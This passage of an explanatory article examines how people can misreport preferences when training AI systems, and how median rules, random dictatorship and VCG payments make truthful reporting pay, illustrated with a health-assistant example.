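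A common way to do this is to describe each demonstration by its features, such as how many direct answers and how many referrals it contains. The robot then fits a set of preferences under which its own expected features match the average of the demonstrations. If person i wants the robot's features to be μᵢ (mu), and φⱼ (phi) stands for the features of person j's demonstration, the most useful demonstration she could give is

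φᵢ = Nμᵢ − Σ φⱼ

where N is the number of people and the sum covers everyone else. This is the same calculation as the pharmacist's nt − S when the operator averaged reports. Often no possible demonstration has exactly these features, so she chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from them. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

Suppose a patient and an emergency doctor each show the example health assistant how to handle ten questions, giving either a direct answer or a referral. The patient wants seven direct answers and three referrals, but the doctor demonstrates two and eight. For the two demonstrations to average (7, 3), the patient would have to demonstrate 2 × (7, 3) − (2, 8) = (12, −2), which is impossible.

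| Patient's demonstration (direct, referrals) | Squared distance from (12, −2) | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 (honest) | 50 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| 9, 1 | 18 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| 10, 0 | 8 | 6, 4 |

She does best by answering all ten questions directly, including the three where she would want a referral herself.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with three features. In an earlier version of the paper, they kept one person's preferences fixed and varied the other's. When the two people's preferences overlapped, the first did best by demonstrating honestly. When the second cared only about a feature that the first didn't value, a false demonstration worked better for the first. The method only approximates the best lie, because coming close to the desired features doesn't always earn the highest reward. The person using it also needs to know what the others will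 demonstrate.

### Making the demonstrator live with the result

In the table, the patient's false demonstration costs her nothing. If the ten questions were about her own health, and she had to rely on the answers, she would give up three referrals that she wanted. Fickinger and colleagues call a game **collegial** if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. They write each person's total reward as

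β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (expected reward from the robot's behaviour)

where β (beta) measures how much the direct results of her own actions matter to her compared with the robot's. They prove that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, every mechanism is "straightforward", which means that nobody's best choice depends on what the others do. The reason is that any demonstration worse than her best one costs her at least 1 unit of reward, and therefore at least β in total. The robot can't give her more than M in return.

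This argument works for a single choice. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the most a person can earn in one step, but a robot that acts for many steps could earn her M at each one, so β must exceed the most the robot could earn her over the whole task.

If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any person's best and second-best rewards. With rewards of up to 10 and a smallest gap of 0.5, β must be above 20. A person who is almost indifferent between two demonstrations loses little by giving the wrong one, so β must be large to deter her.

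These bounds are high because they cover every possible mechanism, including those where a slight change in one demonstration completely changes what the robot does. A less sensitive mechanism needs a much smaller β. Suppose the pharmacist has to use the caution level she reports on her own assistant, while the operator sets everyone else's by averaging the three reports. If she loses one unit for each point of distance from her ideal, then by misreporting by one point she loses β units on her own assistant and gains at most a third of a unit on the others, so she should tell the truth whenever β is above 1/3.

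The result is different if her loss grows with the square of the distance, because a small lie then adds almost nothing to her loss. When the others are honest, her best report is 2 if β is 0, 4.7 if β is 1 and 4.97 if β is 10. She still lies slightly, but the lie quickly becomes negligible as β grows.

Fickinger and colleagues also calculated the effect of β on an ordinary vote. Three people vote on three options, and the option with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose a voter has utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes for her favourite, all three options tie, and she gets 1/3 on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she is better off voting falsely.

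If she also receives the option she votes for, with a β of 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her and the false one is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. A voter with utilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.1 would still vote falsely, because she gives up so little by doing so. Across all possible sets of utilities, the share for which a voter's best choice depends on the other voters falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β), which is about 1.6% when β is 10 and never reaches zero.

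Honest demonstrations can still lead the robot to the wrong choice, because they show only what each person likes best. Suppose two people's utilities for three options are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total utility, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns acting and rewarding them only for options they haven't chosen before. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose options in order of preference. The robot gives more points to options they choose earlier and uses the points to pick its own action. In their simplified model with m options, the best possible total utility is at most a constant times √(m log m) times the robot's expected total.

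### Where AI developers can use this

Most preference data for AI training doesn't meet the conditions for a truthful survey. Even when a person compares only two replies, the developer uses the answer to fit a reward model that also scores other replies. That breaks the rule that an answer must not influence any other decision. In the Borda example, two people helped reply B win by lying about A and C.

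An operator could meet the conditions by holding a vote on one change, such as raising the caution level from 5 to 7, and adopting whatever the majority chose. He would have to rule out a later vote on 6, or the patient might reject a change she liked in the hope of a better one. Everyone would also have to use the chosen setting, because if the doctor could vote for caution and then switch her own assistant back, she would be choosing only for others. In a series of votes, people could vote strategically in one to influence the next, so this approach suits a few important decisions better than thousands of training comparisons.

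Collegial methods suit systems that people use themselves. The operator could let each person choose a caution level for her own assistant, watch which settings people keep for a month, and make the average everyone's permanent setting. But β falls as the machine does more of the acting. If the shared setting will last three years and people care equally about each month, the trial month gives a β of only 1/36, far too low to meet the general bound. Under an average, though, each person's influence also falls as more people take part. If losses are proportional to distance, more than 36 participants would be enough to make honest choices best for anyone who cared only about her own use.

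Having to live with her own choice won't make the emergency doctor choose honestly if she never uses the assistant. Her β is zero, so she can choose the most cautious setting in the trial without any inconvenience to herself. The people with the strongest views about how an AI system treats others may often be in her position. The operator could still ask for her evidence about patients.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that people wouldn't have taught Microsoft's Tay to post racist messages if it had learned from their work accounts, because they would have faced consequences for what they wrote. This would probably have stopped the pranksters, but someone who writes politely because her employer may be reading isn't necessarily showing what she prefers. The operator should discourage lying by making it lead to an outcome the liar likes less, rather than by exposing her to other people's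 disapproval. Otherwise, social desirability bias will replace exaggeration.

Even when people live with the results of their choices, the amount they will pay depends on what they can afford as well as what they want. In the baseball vote, income predicted a yes vote better than any other personal characteristic the researchers recorded. If the operator auctioned influence over the health assistant, a wealthy patient with a mild preference could outbid a poor one who lived far from a clinic and needed direct answers much more. A vote gives them equal influence but doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each of them.

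Habit can bias the results of the month-long trial. A patient might leave her assistant on its original setting because she never opened the menu, and the operator would count this as a preference for that setting. He could reduce this error by randomly assigning people's starting settings and seeing how many change them. Mistakes are harder to remove, since the applicants in Israel misreported their preferences even with real scholarships at stake. Carson and Groves note that people often put much less time and effort into purchases than into a careful survey. So when a patient's considered answer differs from the setting she uses, the operator can't assume that her behaviour is the better evidence.

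## Combining answers so that exaggeration does not pay

An operator who can't make people bear the consequences of their answers can still change the rule for combining those answers. Some rules give nobody a reason to lie and involve no money, but they are rare and all sacrifice some welfare.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that most voting rules sometimes reward lying. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, have at least three possible winners, and accept any ranking of the options. The only such rule that is strategyproof, meaning it never rewards lying, is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular person's favourite.

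There are some ways around the theorem. If there are only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. The operator can also leave part of the decision to chance, accept that people can gain a little by lying, or look for a question on which people's preferences have some structure.

Letting the rule use chance doesn't help much. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's report or chooses between two options fixed in advance. If there are three or more options and the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one person, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and adopts that person's favourite. This result also assumes that people might rank the options in any order, so it leaves open what a rule can achieve when preferences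 have more structure.

### Taking the median

The caution scale in the health assistant example has this structure. The patient wants 3, the pharmacist 5 and the emergency doctor 10, so the median setting is 5. The patient would like a lower setting, but any report from 0 to 5 leaves it at 5, and a higher report raises it, which is worse for her. The doctor would like a higher setting, but any report from 5 to 10 leaves it unchanged, and a report below 5 lowers it. The pharmacist has no reason to misreport because she already gets the setting she wants.

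This works because the three people's preferences are single-peaked: each has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose instead that the patient still wants 3 most, but would rather have 10 than 5, because an assistant that sent everyone to a clinician would force the region to open a clinic near her. If she reports 10, the reports are 5, 10 and 10, and the median rises from 5 to 10, so she benefits from lying.

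The operator doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels, or whether the patient minds too much caution more than too little. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that he can also add fixed votes of his own. If he adds two votes at 7 before seeing the reports, the median becomes 7, and still nobody can gain by lying.

### How badly a strategyproof rule can do

Chatbot replies usually differ in too many ways to fit on one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of respondents. Collecting more answers from each person doesn't raise this limit.

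The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem with a single prompt. Each candidate becomes a reply with its own feature, so a respondent's weights can express any ranking. Her first choice is worth 1 to her, her second choice slightly less, and all the others almost nothing. If the RLHF method were strategyproof, a voting rule that copied its choices would be too. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule without chance would then have to be a dictatorship or be unable to choose more than two of the replies. Both can do very badly:

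- Suppose the dictator ranks reply A first and reply B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The dictator's choice has a total utility of about 1, but B would have had about k.
- If the rule can only ever choose two of the replies, everyone may want a different one, and total utility is then close to zero.

For rules that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a case where each respondent has a favourite nobody else likes, and everyone ranks the same compromise second. With ten respondents, each favourite has a total utility of about 1, and the compromise has almost 10. Choosing a dictator at random never selects the compromise. Rules that can only choose between two fixed replies also rarely select it if enough replies could have been the compromise.

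The proof fails to cover some strategyproof rules that depend on one person's report but aren't dictatorships. For example, the operator could draw a person at random and toss a coin between her first and second choices. She would have no reason to lie, and the compromise, as her second choice, would win half the time. But this rule fails if the compromise is everyone's third choice and still worth almost 1 to each person. The 1/k limit therefore still applies to this rule, but showing this requires a different example.

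The examples for rules that use chance also need many possible replies. If there are only m replies and none has negative utility for anyone, choosing one uniformly at random achieves at least 1/m of the best welfare on average. With a thousand respondents and three replies, this guarantees a third of the best welfare instead of a thousandth.

A random dictatorship that gives everyone an equal chance always achieves at least 1/k if no utility is negative. Let W(a) be the total utility of reply a, let a* be the reply with the highest total, and let aᵢ be person i's favourite:

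1. W(aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ), because nobody else's utility is negative.
2. uᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a*), because aᵢ is her favourite.
3. The average of W(aᵢ) over all k people is therefore at least (1/k) Σ uᵢ(a*) = W(a*)/k.

If utilities can be negative, the first step fails, because one person's favourite may badly harm the others.

### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the 1/k limit by assuming more structure and tolerating a small gain from lying. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a person's answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The method has four steps:

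1. Estimate each person's weights separately from her own answers.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with her answers. The set shrinks as she answers more questions.
3. Pick one list of weights from each person's set, and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of possible medians.
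4. Give each policy the lowest welfare it would have under any of these medians, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

Suppose the assistant's directness can range from −1 (always refer) to 1 (always answer directly). The estimates might look like this:

| Respondent | Estimated weight on directness | Range with an error of up to 0.3 | Range with an error of up to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
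| Patient | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.2 |
| Doctor | −3.0 | −3.3 to −2.7 | −3.7 to −2.3 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

With the smaller error, every possible median is positive, so the method makes the assistant fully direct. The doctor can't change this by claiming a weight of −30. With the larger error, the median might be negative. In the worst case, a fully direct assistant would then score −0.2, a fully cautious one would score −1.2, and one in the middle would score 0, so the method chooses the middle.

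In that second case, the pharmacist can gain by exaggerating. If she answers as if her weight were 2, her range becomes the same as the patient's, and every possible median is positive. The assistant becomes fully direct, which is worth 0.5 to her. She gains only because the estimates are uncertain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the method had the exact reported weights, nobody could gain by lying.

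#### Why the features must be independent

The proof needs the hyperrectangle assumption, which says that the operator can set each of a policy's average features across all prompts anywhere in its range without limiting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. When the number of respondents is odd and their weights are known, this is the same as a majority vote on each feature.

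The assumption fails if the assistant has to trade one feature against another. Suppose the operator must choose between a direct reply with no detail and a detailed reply that isn't direct:

| Respondent | Weight on directness | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pharmacist | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Doctor | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The direct reply wins by 0.6 to 0.5, although the pharmacist prefers the detailed one. If she claims not to care about directness, its median weight falls to 0.3 and the detailed reply wins. She would have no reason to make that claim if the assistant could be both direct and detailed.

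Real replies often involve such trade-offs, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. The method would have a further problem if the operator added the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The size of the median weight would then matter as well as its sign, so the person whose weight is the median could gain by exaggerating.

#### The two error bounds

The first bound limits what respondent i can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, her gain is no more than a constant times

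κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each person answers, and κᵢ (kappa) measures how poorly the questions she answered cover the possible policies. If she answers four times as many questions of the same kind, the bound roughly halves.

The coverage term κᵢ is large if some policy depends heavily on features that were barely tested by the questions the doctor was asked. Suppose the features vary independently, and only one question in a hundred compares replies that differ in directness, by one point. The error in the estimate of her weight on directness is then about ten times as large as if every question did so. An operator who asks her only about emergencies therefore gives her more room to lie about everything else. She can't affect the coverage, because it depends only on the questions.

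Most RLHF theory requires data only about the best policy. Strategyproofness requires data about more policies, because a lie could lead the method to choose any policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if the operator is satisfied with a truthful equilibrium, data covering the policy that honest answers would produce is enough.

The second bound limits how far average welfare falls below the best possible level. If everyone is honest, the shortfall is at most a constant times each of these two terms, added together:

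√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × (worst coverage of the best policy)

The bound's first term comes from the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from errors in estimating people's weights, and it grows with the number of people. To keep the second term constant when the number of people doubles, each person must answer about four times as many questions, which makes the total number of answers about eight times as large. With 10 features, 100 people and a coverage term of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term falls to the level of the first only when each person has given a million answers. The method may do much better in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

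The first term is also too optimistic for some populations. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the lemma behind it assumes only that very large weights are rare. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of 1 on directness and 40% have a weight of −3. As more people take part, the median approaches 1 while the average approaches −0.6. The method then makes the assistant fully direct, even though full caution would give higher average welfare. Adding more people doesn't fix this, because the median and the average need to agree in the population as a whole, as they do when opinions are spread symmetrically.

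Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound for people who choose a way of exaggerating that is always at least as good for them as any other. They argue that such people never reverse the sign of a weight. Such exaggeration can make the result worse for the group when the median and the average disagree, although they argue that it can't. In the first example, the pharmacist's exaggeration moves the assistant from the middle to fully direct. The patient gains 2 and the pharmacist gains 0.5, but the doctor loses 3.

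### Strategyproof rules as menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to combine the weights people report, leaving aside how to estimate them. They adapt an older result about voting to show that every strategyproof rule works like a menu. The other respondents' reports alone determine which system behaviours a person could obtain, and the rule gives her whichever of these she likes best.

When the operator takes the median of the three caution levels, the menus are:

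| Respondent | Other two reports | Settings she could obtain | Her favourite of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, who wants 3 | 5 and 10 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| Pharmacist, who wants 5 | 3 and 10 | 3 to 10 | 5 |
| Doctor, who wants 10 | 3 and 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 |

All three get their favourite setting from their own menu when they tell the truth. With an average, the patient could obtain any setting from 5 to 8.3. She likes 5 best but gets 6 if she tells the truth, so averaging isn't strategyproof. An operator can check other rules the same way, by fixing everyone else's reports, listing the settings one person could obtain, and checking whether the truth gets her the one she likes best.

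Recognising a strategyproof rule is easier than finding one. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete explicit description of the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility, even when there are only a few options, so they study particular families of rules.

### Voting on each query

In one of these families, people vote separately on every question the system will face. When a question has two possible replies, the rule uses each person's reported weights to work out which reply she would choose. It counts a vote for the first reply as 1 and a vote for the second as −1, and combines the votes into a number f between −1 and 1. The system then gives the first reply with probability (1 + f)/2.

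The operator can use different formulas for f, provided that an extra vote for a reply never makes that reply less likely and that the system always gives a reply everyone wants. With a majority vote, f is 1 or −1. The operator could require a two-thirds majority for direct answers about overdoses and a simple majority for other questions. He could also give the pharmacist's vote more weight on questions about medicines, as long as he sets the weights before seeing any reports.

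Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all these rules are strategyproof. A vote on one question doesn't affect any other, and it can only make the reply the person voted for more likely. The lie about A and C that helped reply B win under the Borda count would here only make the system choose C over A more often. Exaggerating every preference also achieves nothing, because multiplying a person's weights doesn't change which reply she prefers.

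The model covers only choices between two given replies, whereas a chatbot writes its own. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the chosen features capturing what people care about, and on knowing roughly which questions will come up after deployment. The operator also has to estimate people's weights from a limited number of answers. This uncertainty can make exaggeration worthwhile again, as the pharmacist's gain under Pessimistic Median of MLEs shows.

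### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship belongs to the same family, with f equal to the weighted average of the votes. The operator can draw one person for the whole deployment or draw someone new for each question. The expected welfare is the same either way, but drawing once risks making the emergency doctor's preferences the rule for everyone.

A simple way to do this would be to train a separate model for each person and choose one at random for every question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as this random choice. They summarise a model by its impact on each feature. To calculate this, they multiply the difference between the two replies on that feature by the model's probability of giving the first reply minus one half, then average over all the questions. A person's welfare is the sum of these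 impacts, each multiplied by her weight on that feature. The operator averages the impacts of each person's best model, then finds the model weights that produce this average.

Suppose one of three people wants a direct answer and the other two want a referral. Random dictatorship gives a direct answer a third of the time. A single model does the same if it scores the referral 0.69 higher, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a two-thirds probability of a referral. With many kinds of question, the model's probabilities may differ from random dictatorship's on particular questions, although everyone's overall welfare is the same. If everyone agrees on some questions, welfare may match only approximately, because a model with finite weights never chooses a reply with certainty.

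Their results suggest a way to adapt ordinary RLHF. The operator could estimate which reply each person prefers on every training question, then train on these estimates instead of the person's original, less consistent answers. If everyone supplied the same share of labels and the training questions matched those in deployment, the result would be a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test this procedure.

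### Welfare losses in four domains

The 1/k guarantee for random dictatorship is compatible with the worst case found by Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which nearly all the welfare is lost, because the two results define zero welfare differently. In an earlier example, a patient preferred a direct answer by 3 units and two others preferred a referral by 0.2 each. If each person gets zero from the reply they like less, random dictatorship achieves about 1.27 of a possible 3, or 42%. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure how much better a system is than choosing replies at random. By that standard, random dictatorship does worse than random choice here, scoring −0.43 when the best possible score is 1.3.

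They also calculated the loss using people's actual choices in four domains, after estimating each person's weights from her answers. The kidney data came from people choosing between patients, and the food data from 19 stakeholders in a programme that delivers surplus food. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The trolley problems came from the Moral Machine website, where people chose whom a vehicle should spare. The average majority margin is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side.

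| Domain | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. A margin of 0.66 is an 83–17 split, and a margin of 0.41 is roughly 70–30. If everyone cared equally about every question and the margin were always 0.66, random dictatorship would lose 34%. In the kidney data it lost less than half of that, because the majorities were larger on the questions that mattered most to the group.

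These figures depend on how well the researchers estimated people's weights. On answers held back for testing, the weights correctly predicted 88% of choices about kidneys but only 60% of choices in a sample of trolley problems. Poor estimates can make people seem to disagree more than they do, so the reported loss for trolley problems may be too high.

The comparison also assumes that the operator could have achieved the best possible welfare by adding up honest preferences. In practice, that rule rewards exaggeration, so its advantage over random dictatorship may be smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't include a majority vote on each query in this comparison. Majority voting would lose no welfare on questions where the majority's choice was also better for the group, whereas random dictatorship would still sometimes follow the minority.

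### What the operator gives up

A strategyproof rule can't count **strength of preference** as fully as a simple sum does. Suppose the emergency doctor loses four units of utility for each point between the caution level and her ideal, while the others lose one. The group loses 22 units at the median of 5 but only 12 at a setting of 10. If the operator gave the doctor more weight because she said she cared more, everyone would have a reason to say the same. The median and a vote on each query can't account for how strongly people care, but the operator could charge people for their influence, which the next section covers.

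Minorities can lose every time under majority rule. If the same 40% of respondents want direct answers on every topic, a vote on each query never gives them one. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen respondent on each query, gives them direct answers 40% of the time, but two people with the same chest pain may then get opposite advice. It also benefits the group less. If everyone cares equally and the split is 60–40, it improves on random replies by only a fifth as much as a majority vote does.

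Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare would all leave some annotators in the chatbot data worse off than random replies would. They suggest maximising total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum level. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose. The minimum also gives people a reason to exaggerate again. Suppose a patient prefers direct answers by 1 unit, two others prefer referrals by 2 units each, and nobody may be more than 0.4 units worse off than with random replies. If everyone is honest, the assistant gives direct answers 10% of the time. If the patient claims to prefer them by 3 units, it has to give them 37% of the time.

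The operator also needs to know which answers came from the same person. Pooled comparisons don't show whether ten votes for referrals came from ten people or from one. Giving each person a random code would solve this without recording names, but the operator also needs enough answers from each person to estimate their preferences. This is hard if each doctor answers only a few questions, and the estimates will be least reliable for those with the least time.

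### Coalitions and duplicate accounts

Strategyproofness protects against one person lying at a time, so groups may still gain by lying together. On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, the median protects against this too. If a professional body tells members who want more caution than the median to report 10, the median does not change. The body can raise it only by persuading members who want less caution to report against their own interests.

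Votes on several questions are easier for a group to manipulate, because its members can trade. Suppose the three stakeholders vote on whether the assistant should state exact doses and whether it should recommend talking to a pharmacist first:

| Respondent | Effect of stating doses | Effect of recommending a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | +3 | −1 |
| Pharmacist | −1 | +3 |
| Doctor | −3 | −3 |

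With honest votes, both proposals fail by two to one. If the patient and the pharmacist agree to support each other's proposal, both pass. They each gain 2 and the doctor loses 6, so the group is worse off. The deal would also benefit the patient and the pharmacist under random dictatorship.

The deal depends on trust, however, because the patient and the pharmacist are each better off voting honestly, whatever the other does. Keeping votes secret makes it harder for them to check that the other has kept her promise. An operator who publishes individual answers for transparency makes such deals easier to enforce.

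Duplicate accounts are a more serious problem because they require no cooperation. If the patient registers two extra accounts and reports 3 from all three accounts, the reports are 3, 3, 3, 5 and 10, and the median falls from 5 to 3. Under random dictatorship, her chance of being drawn rises from one in three to three in five.

Many honest respondents dilute the effect of fake accounts, but the median doesn't necessarily protect against them better than the average. Suppose 1,000 people have ideals spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one person adds 100 fake accounts that all report 0. The median falls from 5 to 4.5, and the average falls from 5 to about 4.55. The median would move much less if most people wanted settings close to 5. A rule that is strategyproof when everyone has one account can still give a person with a hundred accounts a large effect on the result.

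The operator therefore has to check that each person takes part only once, without making people fear that others will see their answers. He could have a separate organisation verify identities and issue one random code per person, then give him the codes but not the names. This wouldn't stop a campaign group from recruiting hundreds of real people who share its views. Their answers may all be honest, but the result could still misrepresent the region if nobody recruits the people who disagree. The operator can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of residents instead of accepting everyone who signs up.

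## Charging people for their influence on the outcome

An operator can take account of how much each person cares and still make truthful reporting everyone's best strategy by charging people for changing the outcome. The standard charge is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. Each person pays the loss her report causes to the others.

### The price of changing the outcome

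Suppose the operator of the illustrative health assistant has to choose between version A, which answers directly, and version B, which is more cautious. Version A is worth $5 to the patient. Version B is worth $3 to the pharmacist and $4 to the emergency doctor, and none of them puts any value on the other version. The operator adds up the reports and chooses B, by 7 to 5. He then works out what he would have chosen without each person's report:

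| Person | Choice without her | Others' value from that choice | Others' value from B | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | B (7 to 0) | $7 | $7 | $0 |
| Pharmacist | A (5 to 4) | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| Doctor | A (5 to 3) | $5 | $3 | $2 |

If the patient claims that A is worth $8 to her, A wins by $8 to $7. The other two lose the $7 they would have had without her, so she pays $7 for a version worth $5 to her. The pharmacist can't reduce her bill by understating her value either. She pays $1 for any claim above $1, and if she claims less than $1, A wins and she loses a version worth $2 more to her than she would have paid.

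In general, if the operator chooses outcome x* and person j reports the value vⱼ(x) for outcome x, person i pays

pᵢ = max over x of Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*)

where both sums leave out person i. She can't affect the first term. The second means that she ends up with her own value from x* plus everyone else's reported value from it, minus a constant. She therefore wants the operator to choose the outcome with the highest total, counting her real value, and he will do that if she reports it. This is true whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof.

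The charge lets the operator take into account how strongly people care. Suppose again that the doctor loses four units for each point between the caution level and her ideal of 10, while the others lose one for each point from theirs, and that each unit is a dollar. The operator chooses 10 because it makes the group's total loss smallest. Without the doctor, he would have chosen a setting between 3 and 5, where the other two lose $2 in total. At 10 they lose $12, so she pays the $10 difference. She is better off paying, because she would have lost $20 at a setting of 5. If she cared no more than the others and only claimed to, she would pay $10 to avoid a loss of $5.

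### Training one model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG payments to language models. They imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its number of members and a reward model that scores every possible reply. The company then chooses the model θ (theta) that maximises

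Σ wᵢvᵢ(θ) − D(θ)

where wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ is the average score its reward model gives to the trained model's replies, and D is a penalty for drifting from the initial model. Scores can't be negative, and each group's highest score has to be 1 (or, in another version, its scores have to add up to 1). A group therefore can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores.

A group can still gain by lowering the score it reports for the reply it likes least. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, some lie of this kind does better than telling the truth whatever the other groups report, if the group prefers some replies to others and its lowest score is above zero. If its lowest score is zero, they show that another lie does better than telling the truth under a further condition, which they expect to hold in most cases.

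Ordinary VCG payments don't allow for the penalty D. Sun and colleagues include it by subtracting D from the other groups' welfare when they calculate the charge, as if one more participant wanted the model to stay the way it was. To see the effect, suppose there are only two replies, which the initial model gives equally often, and two people. The patient scores a direct reply 1 and a referral 0.4, and the doctor scores them 0.5 and 1. With the usual penalty, at a weight of 1, the results are:

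| Patient's score for a referral | Chance of a direct reply | Real value to her | She pays | She keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the truth) | 52% | 0.715 | 0.045 | 0.670 |
| 0 (a lie) | 62% | 0.773 | 0.122 | 0.651 |

The lie gets her a model she likes better, but the charge rises by more than her gain.

The operator has little freedom to change these charges. Sun and colleagues prove that, for the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes truthful reporting a group's best choice under this training method can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report. The operator could add a flat fee, for example, but couldn't lower the price of influence.

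Small measurement errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the score the company uses for each reply is within ε of the reported score, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. For example, if the error is at most 0.02, a group of five can gain at most 0.2, while the best possible model would be worth 5 to it. But the error must stay within ε for every possible reply, and a reward model can be badly wrong about unusual ones.

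Calculating the charges exactly takes a lot of computing power, because the company has to train an extra model for each group, with that group left out. Ten hospitals would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation, but then telling the truth is no longer guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness in theory but may leave the company owing money to some groups.

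Nisan and Ronen (2007) point out in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that VCG requires the operator to find the best outcome, which can be infeasible in complex problems. The argument for truth-telling depends on finding that outcome. If training finds only a fairly good model, a group might get a better one by submitting a false reward model that happens to steer training towards it.

### Tests with a language model

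Sun and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by choosing from a finite set of models. They started with Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and trained one version to be harmless and another to be funny. They blended these in different proportions and selected the blend with the highest total welfare, including the penalty. They did the same for two measures of how well a model summarises Reddit posts. Each test had two groups, and one either overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies could get the lying group a model it valued more, but after the VCG payment it never did better than by telling the truth.

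They give exact figures for similar tests with three groups, which cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These tests used scores from an earlier paper. In two of them the first group overstated its size:

| Real sizes of the groups | Size the first group claims | Value of the model to it | It pays | It keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | The truth | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 times the truth | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
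| 4, 5, 3 | The truth | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 1.5 times the truth | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Twice the truth | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 |

An honest group can pay most of what the model is worth to it (79% in the first row). In the fourth row, lying made no difference, probably because the choice of models was limited.

In a separate simulation with no language model, one of five groups shifted some of its reported value from its least preferred outcome to its favourite. Shifting 0.1 would have gained the group about 0.018 without payments, but with payments it lost 0.0056. When it shifted only 0.001, it lost just 0.00001. The charge therefore deters large exaggerations much better than small ones, and someone who exaggerates slightly out of habit would hardly notice the loss.

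No people took part in any of these tests. Sun and colleagues had already proved that reporting truthfully is best when the company can find the best model, so the experiments mainly add the finding that people would gain from simple lies in a realistic model if there were no charge.

### Learning the values from comparisons

Few stakeholders could supply a complete reward model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate VCG payments from pairwise comparisons instead. It is about allocating resources and doesn't involve language models. Its main example is a grid operator who needs households to use less electricity at certain times. A household may not know what an hour without heating costs it in dollars, but it can say which of two plans it prefers.

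The method works like this:

1. Choose K comparisons for each household by D-optimal design, which favours informative questions.
2. Collect the answers and assume that honest ones follow the Bradley–Terry model.
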